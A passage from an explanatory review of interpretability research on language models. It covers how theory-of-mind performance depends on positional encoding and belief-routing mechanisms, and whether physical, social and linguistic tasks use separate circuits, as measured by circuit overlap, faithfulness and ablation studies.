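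Wu and colleagues trace the damage to *positional encoding*, the way a model represents the order of tokens. In attention, a vector called a query, from the current token, is multiplied by a vector called a key from each available token, and a larger product means more attention. (These keys are unrelated to the ones in model editing.) Most of the models tested use rotary positional encoding, which splits queries and keys into pairs of entries and rotates each pair. At position p, pair number m turns by the angle

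θ = p · (1/50000)^(2m/d)

where d is the number of entries per attention head. If the query is at position 9 and the key at position 4, the angle between them changes by five steps, whatever their absolute positions. The product therefore reflects how far apart the tokens are.

In these models, a few rotation speeds carry unusually large activations, and the sensitive weights cluster around them. Changing these weights mainly affects the key of the first token, called an attention sink because many attention heads normally direct spare attention to it. At the positions where the sink shifted, the average angle between the query and the first token's key grew from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees, and both vectors became slightly shorter. Going by these averages, their dot product falls by about a fifth. Attention that would have gone to the first token then spreads to others. In one example, a head that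 used to attend to words such as "the" and "of" attends to commas instead. Jamba, the only model tested without rotary encoding, did not lose accuracy.

This makes the loss of theory of mind easier to understand. A model that attends to the wrong words may miss that Linda phoned James, just as it may skip a word when repeating a text. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, said in a Stevens Institute of Technology press release that models use patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs" and make social inferences. The experiments provide stronger evidence that these patterns matter for following a story than that they have any special connection with beliefs.

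They also do not show that the sensitive weights store anything about beliefs, because an answer can depend on a weight that only passes information on. Suppose the rest of a model processes the story and computes evidence s for "drawer", and one weight w passes this on as the output w · s. If s is 4, changing w by 1 changes the output by 4. The weight is highly sensitive, and setting it to zero destroys the answer, but it contains nothing about James, keys or beliefs. It would be just as sensitive if s were evidence for a colour or a date.

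### Separating belief from reality

More recent experiments trace how a model distinguishes what a character believes from what is true in a particular text. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model, when asked about a character's belief, goes back to what the character saw and retrieves the answer from there.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They looked for small sets of directions in the hidden state that change the answer predictably when copied from another run, and found two such sets, at different tokens.

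The first holds the colour, since copying it from a run with another colour changes the answer to that colour. Directions found by changing what Anna thinks also changed the model's answer about reality, with 87–95% of their full effect in three model families. This *value slot* therefore does not determine whether the colour belongs to Anna's belief or to the world. A probe at the same token could still distinguish the two perfectly, another case of a probe finding information that this part of the mechanism does not use.

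The second, which they call a *router*, is at the end of the question and selects which colour to report. When the researchers copied it from a text about someone's belief about a different object, in a different colour, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be. It never gave the colour from the other text. A separate router switched answers back to the real colour. Using the wrong router had at most 16% of the effect in the main comparison.

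The routers meet the test of removal better than any of the localizers do. When the researchers removed the belief router's directions from a normal run of OLMo-2 7B, accuracy on what Anna thinks fell from 95.6% to zero. Removing the reality router cut accuracy on the real colour from 100% to 2.2%, and removing the same number of random directions made almost no difference. There is some evidence that the router generalizes, because in one Qwen model it also worked when the text said "reckons" or "is convinced" instead of "believes". But all the texts come from a few templates, and nearly all the answers are colours.

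The router may not be specific to minds. Steele, Wen and Han's companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), compares beliefs with other departures from reality, such as "In the painting, the cup is green", "yesterday" and "if things were different". Directions trained on one of these contexts also controlled the others, and belief was not specially separated from the rest. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect on the original context, transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5 3B, 0.89 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3 3B.

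This may help explain why localizers find so little. A painting that shows a blue cup as green is much like an outdated photograph. If a model handles false photographs and false beliefs with the same mechanism, contrasting them will cancel out the part that a researcher hopes to find. The remaining units could be ones that respond to people's names or to words such as "thinks". However, the companion experiments used small models and beliefs that the text states outright, so beliefs that a model has to infer might still involve additional mechanisms.

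Inferred beliefs do need an extra step compared with stated ones. In one test, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. Switching which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5 7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. But directions trained on stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, with at least 74% of their full effect in the base models. Both kinds of belief therefore seem to end up in the same value slot.

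In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 3B a rule under which blue or green things go to Anna and red or brown things go to Ben. Directions trained to change the colour the model reported did so every time, but never changed its choice of recipient. Other directions changed the recipient every time and the reported colour in 32% of cases. In Falcon3 the separation was only partial. Changing what a model reports about a situation therefore does not always change its conclusions, much as editing a definition can leave the classification of instances unchanged.

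Attention heads may also matter. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that discovers mechanisms in models, ranks heads by Fisher information and identifies "belief heads" in Pythia and OLMo models. Masking these heads lowers performance on the belief tasks, and in Pythia 1B their importance grew during training along with the abilities they support. The ranking again measures sensitivity, so showing that the heads are specific to belief would require testing how masking them affects performance on tasks about paintings, past events and the contents of boxes.

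### Emotions and norms

In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) added a steering vector to Gemma 3 4B's activations, which raised its accuracy on 1,000 questions about characters' beliefs from 32.5% to 46.7%. Steering also increased activity related to perceiving and valuing emotions and decreased activity related to questioning and analytical thinking, as measured by probes for 45 mental activities. Chulo and Joshi conclude that emotional understanding, not analytical reasoning, mediates successful theory of mind.

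The probes show that the two changes occurred together, but not that the emotion-related activations caused the improvement. The steering vector could have improved the answers and activated the emotion probes separately, perhaps by making the model attend more to the characters. To test this, one could hold the emotion-related activations at their normal level during steering and see whether the improvement disappears. The steered model's accuracy was also still low, slightly below chance if each question had two possible answers, as is usual in this benchmark.

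The MoralIntent suite comes closest to a search for social norms, since its target questions are about whether an action was permissible or forbidden. Its texts reliably produced different activations, but ablating the selected units harmed theory of mind no more than ablating the controls. A fairer test for norms would compare the effect of ablation on judgements of whether an action is permissible, which require a norm, with its effect on judgements of whether an action is merely unwise, which do not.

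## Whether physical, social and linguistic tasks use separate circuits

Localizers select units by comparing their responses to two kinds of text, whereas circuit discovery selects components by their estimated effect on the model's answer. Researchers can apply circuit discovery to many tasks in the same model and compare the components it selects for reasoning about people, reasoning about objects, and grammar.

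### From a minimal pair to a circuit

In one minimal pair that Han and colleagues adapted from EWoK, the prompt begins with either "Ali is making Wei feel worse" or "Ali is making Wei feel better", and the model has to answer whether Ali is helping or coercing Wei. Activation patching tests a single neuron by running the model on the "worse" version, replacing that neuron's value with its value from the "better" version, and checking whether the answer shifts towards "helping".

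Testing every neuron this way would take one run per neuron, and the largest model in the study has 2.5 million MLP neurons. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once. If neuron i has activation z in the original version and z′ in the alternative, its score is

(z − z′) · ∂L/∂z

where L is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the other one. For example, a neuron with activations of 0.9 and 0.2 and a derivative of 0.5 scores 0.35. A neuron that distinguishes the two versions equally well but has no influence on the answer has a derivative of zero, so it scores zero. A localizer could have selected it.

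The formula assumes that L changes in a straight line between the two versions, which is often inaccurate. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, therefore average the derivative over several points in between. Their main circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP layers rather than neurons. They also check that each circuit is sufficient by giving everything outside it the activations from the alternative version. If m is the full model's performance, m₀ its performance with everything replaced, and m_C its performance with only the circuit intact, the circuit's *faithfulness* is

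F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

With invented values of 4, −4 and 2.8, F would be 6.8/8 = 0.85, the minimum they required. Han and colleagues instead took the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task, without testing whether these neurons were sufficient for the task, so their "circuits" are sets of influential neurons rather than complete mechanisms.

Hanna and colleagues also criticize the localizer experiments on language. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and setting them to zero can severely impair a model on any task. They suspect that localizers select such units. Ranking units by t-value reduces this risk somewhat because it accounts for each unit's variability, but comparing the damage with that from zeroing random units does not rule the problem out.

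### How to read an overlap score

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The neurons in this table are invented:

| Task | Influential neurons (invented) |
|---|---|
| Does it float or sink? | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Does it melt or freeze? | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| Is Ali helping or coercing? | A, J, K, L, M, N |

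The neuron sets for the two physical tasks contain nine distinct neurons and share three of them, an overlap of 0.33. Those three make up half of each set. The sets for floating and helping share one of eleven, an overlap of 0.09. Neuron A is in all three sets, so it may do something that every task needs.

Low overlap scores can still be far above chance. Two random selections of 0.1% of a model's neurons would have an expected score of about 0.0005. The score drops when circuits differ in size. If a circuit with 10 components lies entirely inside one with 100, their score is 0.10.

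Hanna and colleagues also measure cross-task faithfulness, because overlap does not show how much the shared components matter to each task. They keep only the circuit found for one task and test how well the model then performs another.

### Getting the form of language right

Their study tests a distinction from cognitive science between formal linguistic competence, which means getting the form of language right, and functional competence, which means using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation. (Han and colleagues use "formal reasoning" for mathematics, logic and code, which count as functional here.)

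The five formal tasks cover subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns, words such as "ever" that need a negative context, category names such as "flower" for roses, and plurals of invented words. In the functional tasks, the model must name the person who receives an object, report which object is in a box, give an object's colour, continue "from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year, and match countries with capitals. Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning because language models were generally poor at it. They tested five base models with 2–8 billion weights.

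| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Circuit overlap barely distinguishes the two groups. It was highest, at 0.43, between naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, which are almost the same task. Overlap averaged 0.27 among the tasks about recipients, boxes and colours, which all involve keeping track of a situation. The circuits for symbolic arithmetic and for comparing years had little in common, although both tasks involve numbers.

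Cross-task faithfulness separates the groups better. One task's circuit typically recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another task in the same group, and almost none on a task in a different group. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks ended up together. The grouping was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or of individual neurons. A formal circuit therefore seems to contain some of the components that matter most for other formal tasks, even though the circuits mostly differ.

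Every circuit included all of the model's MLP layers. Leaving out the connections shared by every circuit only lowered the median overlap from 0.11 to 0.10, so this common part does not explain all the overlap. The overlap is also not only due to the functional tasks being written in English, because symbolic arithmetic and repeating a random token, which involve no sentences, still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal tasks.

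### Forty-six tasks in larger models

Han and colleagues directly compared reasoning about objects with reasoning about people. Their 46 tasks consist of 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning, 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. In the physical tasks, the model decides, for example, whether something floats or sinks, bounces or breaks, or dissolves or settles. The social tasks cover emotions, desires, relationships and norms. In three of them, taken from EWoK, the model decides whether someone believes or doubts something, is another person's boss or subordinate, or is helping or coercing someone.

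The domains correspond to networks in the human brain, but the researchers note that brain-imaging studies have not tested many of the tasks. They used six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion weights, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each model, they kept only the pairs where it got both versions right, and only the tasks where it did so at least 60% of the time. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

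The influential neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average when the tasks were in the same domain, compared with 3.0% when they were in different domains. The difference appeared in all six models. An algorithm that grouped the tasks using only this overlap came close to reproducing the four domains. Its adjusted Rand index was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

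Still, "modular" is a strong word for these results. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 12.9% means that about 23% of the neurons in each set are shared, so most of the neurons that influence a typical task do not influence another task in the same domain.

To test whether the neurons affect accuracy, the researchers selected them using one task and ablated them on another by replacing their activations with those from the second task's alternative version, which favours the wrong answer. The table gives overlap in percent and accuracy losses in percentage points.

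| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Ablation lowered scores by an average of 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. The within-domain average reflects arithmetic, logic and code more than people or objects, because 380 of the 580 comparisons behind it test formal reasoning. Weighting the four domains equally reduces it to 19.1 points.

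The evidence for separate circuits is strongest for language and formal reasoning and weakest for social reasoning. Disabling the neurons identified from social tasks lowered scores about four times as much on social tasks as on other tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Disabling neurons from other domains lowered scores on social tasks by 3.7 points, about half as much as disabling the social neurons did, and this difference was not significant either (p = 0.146).

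The losses also depend strongly on the kind of ablation. In Qwen2.5 32B, inserting activations from the alternative version lowered scores on other physical tasks by 14.9 points. Setting the same neurons to their average values lowered them by 1.8 points, and setting the neurons to zero lowered them by 3.7. For social tasks, the losses were 5.6, 1.9 and 1.5 points, respectively. The pattern across domains was similar each time, but these neurons seem to impair performance much more when they carry the wrong information than when they carry none. Other components can presumably perform most of the computation without them.

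### Why the two studies differ

The separation is strongest among the most influential neurons. When Han and colleagues selected the top 0.05% of neurons for each task, overlap was 5.4 times as high within domains as between them. With the top 5%, it was only 1.4 times as high (14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them). They explain that a wider selection adds weaker, less specialized neurons, and that larger selections tend to overlap more anyway.

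This may explain much of the apparent conflict with Hanna and colleagues, whose circuits had to be large enough to perform the task nearly as well as the whole model. Such a circuit must include general-purpose components as well as task-specific ones. Their neuron circuits were much larger than 0.1% of the model.

The two studies also define "neuron" differently. Han and colleagues use the entries of the long vector inside the MLP, whereas Hanna and colleagues build their neuron circuits from the outputs of whole components. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from the entries inside the MLP could be about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. The same specialized mechanism might therefore appear to involve far fewer neurons in Han and colleagues' study than in Hanna and colleagues' study.

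However, Han and colleagues examined only the last token before the answer and did not examine attention heads. In factual recall, much of the information about a subject enters the hidden state at the subject's last token. If something similar happens with charcoal, the model may retrieve what charcoal does to light at the word "charcoal", outside the part of the network they examined. The neurons they identified could then be specialized mainly in turning a conclusion into an answer.

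### Wording, format and answers

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings, so neurons that respond to a topic could produce the same four groups without doing any domain-specific reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first ran the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which can represent many of these words but cannot solve most of the tasks. They found a division between language and everything else, but not between formal, physical and social reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning pair, and so got both right for only 3–9% of the pairs, far below chance. Attribution patching identifies neurons that cause the answer to change, so there was little to find in GPT-2, whatever produces the groups in larger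 models.

They also grouped the tasks by four measures of prompt similarity. The best of these was SBERT, a model trained to match people's judgements of whether sentences have similar meanings. Grouping tasks by SBERT similarity matched the domains much less closely than grouping them by neurons, with an index of 0.39 compared with 0.78. In a regression, belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after controlling for prompt similarity, but the coefficient was only 0.14 with SBERT, compared with 0.38–0.47 with the cruder measures. Similarity in meaning seems to account for a good part of the pattern, but not all.

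Arithmetic in symbols ("132 − 129 =") draws on the same neurons as arithmetic in words, so these neurons do not respond only to digits and signs. Format could more plausibly explain why the physical tasks share neurons, since seven of the nine use the same template, with two solved examples followed by the case to judge. Three social tasks have a similar layout. If layout were the main reason, those three should share more neurons with the physical tasks than with the other social tasks, which would be easy to check.

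The answer words may matter more, because the researchers measured neurons just before the model produces them. Arithmetic ends in numbers, and many of the social tasks end in words for feelings or moral verdicts. A neuron that promotes words for feelings would be influential in several emotion tasks, even if other components had determined how the person feels. Comparing prompts does not fully control for this, but giving physical and social tasks the same two answers, such as "yes" and "no", would.

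### Neurons for size, speed and temperature

Han and colleagues report their ablations by domain, not by concept, and they change activations, not weights.

Arora and colleagues studied narrower categories in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked the model for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages, using 54 prompts in all. They then searched for MLP neurons whose attribution scores distinguished one pair of words from the others, regardless of language.

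The AUROC measures how selective a neuron is for an attribute such as temperature. It is the probability that the neuron's score is higher for a randomly chosen prompt about that attribute than for a randomly chosen prompt about something else. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Two neurons in layer 14 reached 1.00, one for temperature and the other for size, and a neuron in layer 16 reached 0.97 for speed. Each contributed about 1% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens when the prompt was about its own attribute, and nothing measurable otherwise. Other neurons favoured individual words, such as one in layer 16 that favoured "hot".

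With 18 prompts for each attribute, separation this clean is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It also holds across languages with different scripts, so it doesn't simply depend on spelling. But the same three pairs of words recur throughout, so a "temperature" neuron might only reflect that the topic is temperature. The researchers steered the neurons for "Texas" but did not report steering these. A useful test would be whether changing the temperature neuron affects the model's judgement of whether butter melts in a hot car, but not its judgement of whether the butter fits in a cup.

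Some neurons had scores in more than one category. One in layer 21 had a strong negative score for size, a weaker negative score for speed, and a score near zero for temperature. The search found no single neuron for the relation "opposite of" itself. That is only one relation in one model, but "left" and "help" are also relations, so they might be harder to find than attributes such as size.

### How a model works out who "he" is

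Tasks may share attention heads even when they don't share neurons. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, studied Winograd sentences, in which one word determines what a pronoun refers to. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul, but if the last word is "available", "he" is George. Readers can't tell which from the grammar, so they have to know something about phone calls.

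The researchers masked the pronoun and had ALBERT, a model that reads the words on both sides of a gap, choose between the two names. They swapped internal states between the two versions of each sentence and measured the effect on

P(Paul) / P(George)

In a second version of the task, grammar alone determined the answer, as in "They tried to call George but ___ weren't ___" or the same sentence with "wasn't". In a third version, the last words were synonyms ("accessible" and "available"), so swapping states should not change the answer, and the swap had no significant effect.

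Of ALBERT's 64 attention heads, 23 had a significant effect in at least one layer. Heads 8 and 11 first move information from the decisive word to other parts of the sentence, such as the comma. Heads 45 and 53 then pass it to the two names, and in the last layer head 60 attends from the gap to one of them. When grammar determines the answer, the information moves more directly from the verb to the gap.

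The two routes are only partly separate. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so head 8 is the same at every depth. In one example sentence, this head carries information from the verb to the gap when grammar determines the answer, but mainly affects other places, including the comma, when the meaning of the last word determines it. The head seems to be a general carrier of information whose role differs between sentences.

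The main analysis covers only the 58 of 200 sentence pairs that ALBERT solved by a strict standard in both the commonsense and the grammatical form. Yamakoshi and colleagues warn that the model may rely on shortcuts, such as preferring "pie" to "boat" before "was tasty" regardless of the rest of the sentence, although a further analysis made this seem unlikely. Swapping one head at a time also misses heads that can perform the same function. The experiment separates common sense from grammar, but because its sentences mix physical and social situations, it does not separate physical from social common sense.

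### Separate parts, or the same parts used differently

There is good evidence that language and formal reasoning use some specialized neurons. Ablating the language neurons hardly affected performance in the other domains, which is hard to explain if every task relies on the same neurons in different ways. Physical reasoning is less distinct, since its neurons overlap the most with those of other domains and ablating them does the most damage to performance in other domains. The social results are also consistent with a specialized system, but they could be explained about equally well by several related tasks having similar answers.

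Other parts of the network look shared. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found runs through all the MLP layers, and head 8 in ALBERT is used for both grammar and common sense. Steele and colleagues' experiments on beliefs also suggest sharing, since one value slot held the colour whether it was the one Anna believed or the real one. Within one model, attention heads and much of the MLP computation could be general, while a small number of neurons near the output depend on the kind of question.

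This arrangement would make a concept hard to edit. Changing the general machinery would affect unrelated tasks, while changing the neurons near the output might alter the answers to only one kind of question. Another reason for caution is that Hase and colleagues found that, for facts, knowing which components are active in recall hardly helped to predict where an edit would work.

The EWoK tasks in Han and colleagues' collection would allow a narrower test. One could ablate the neurons selected for helping and coercing, then ask the model both who is helping whom and who is whose boss. Both questions offer two opposing descriptions of how two people relate. If only the answers about helping changed, and they also changed for new people and wordings, that would be evidence that part of the model handles "help" rather than social questions in general.
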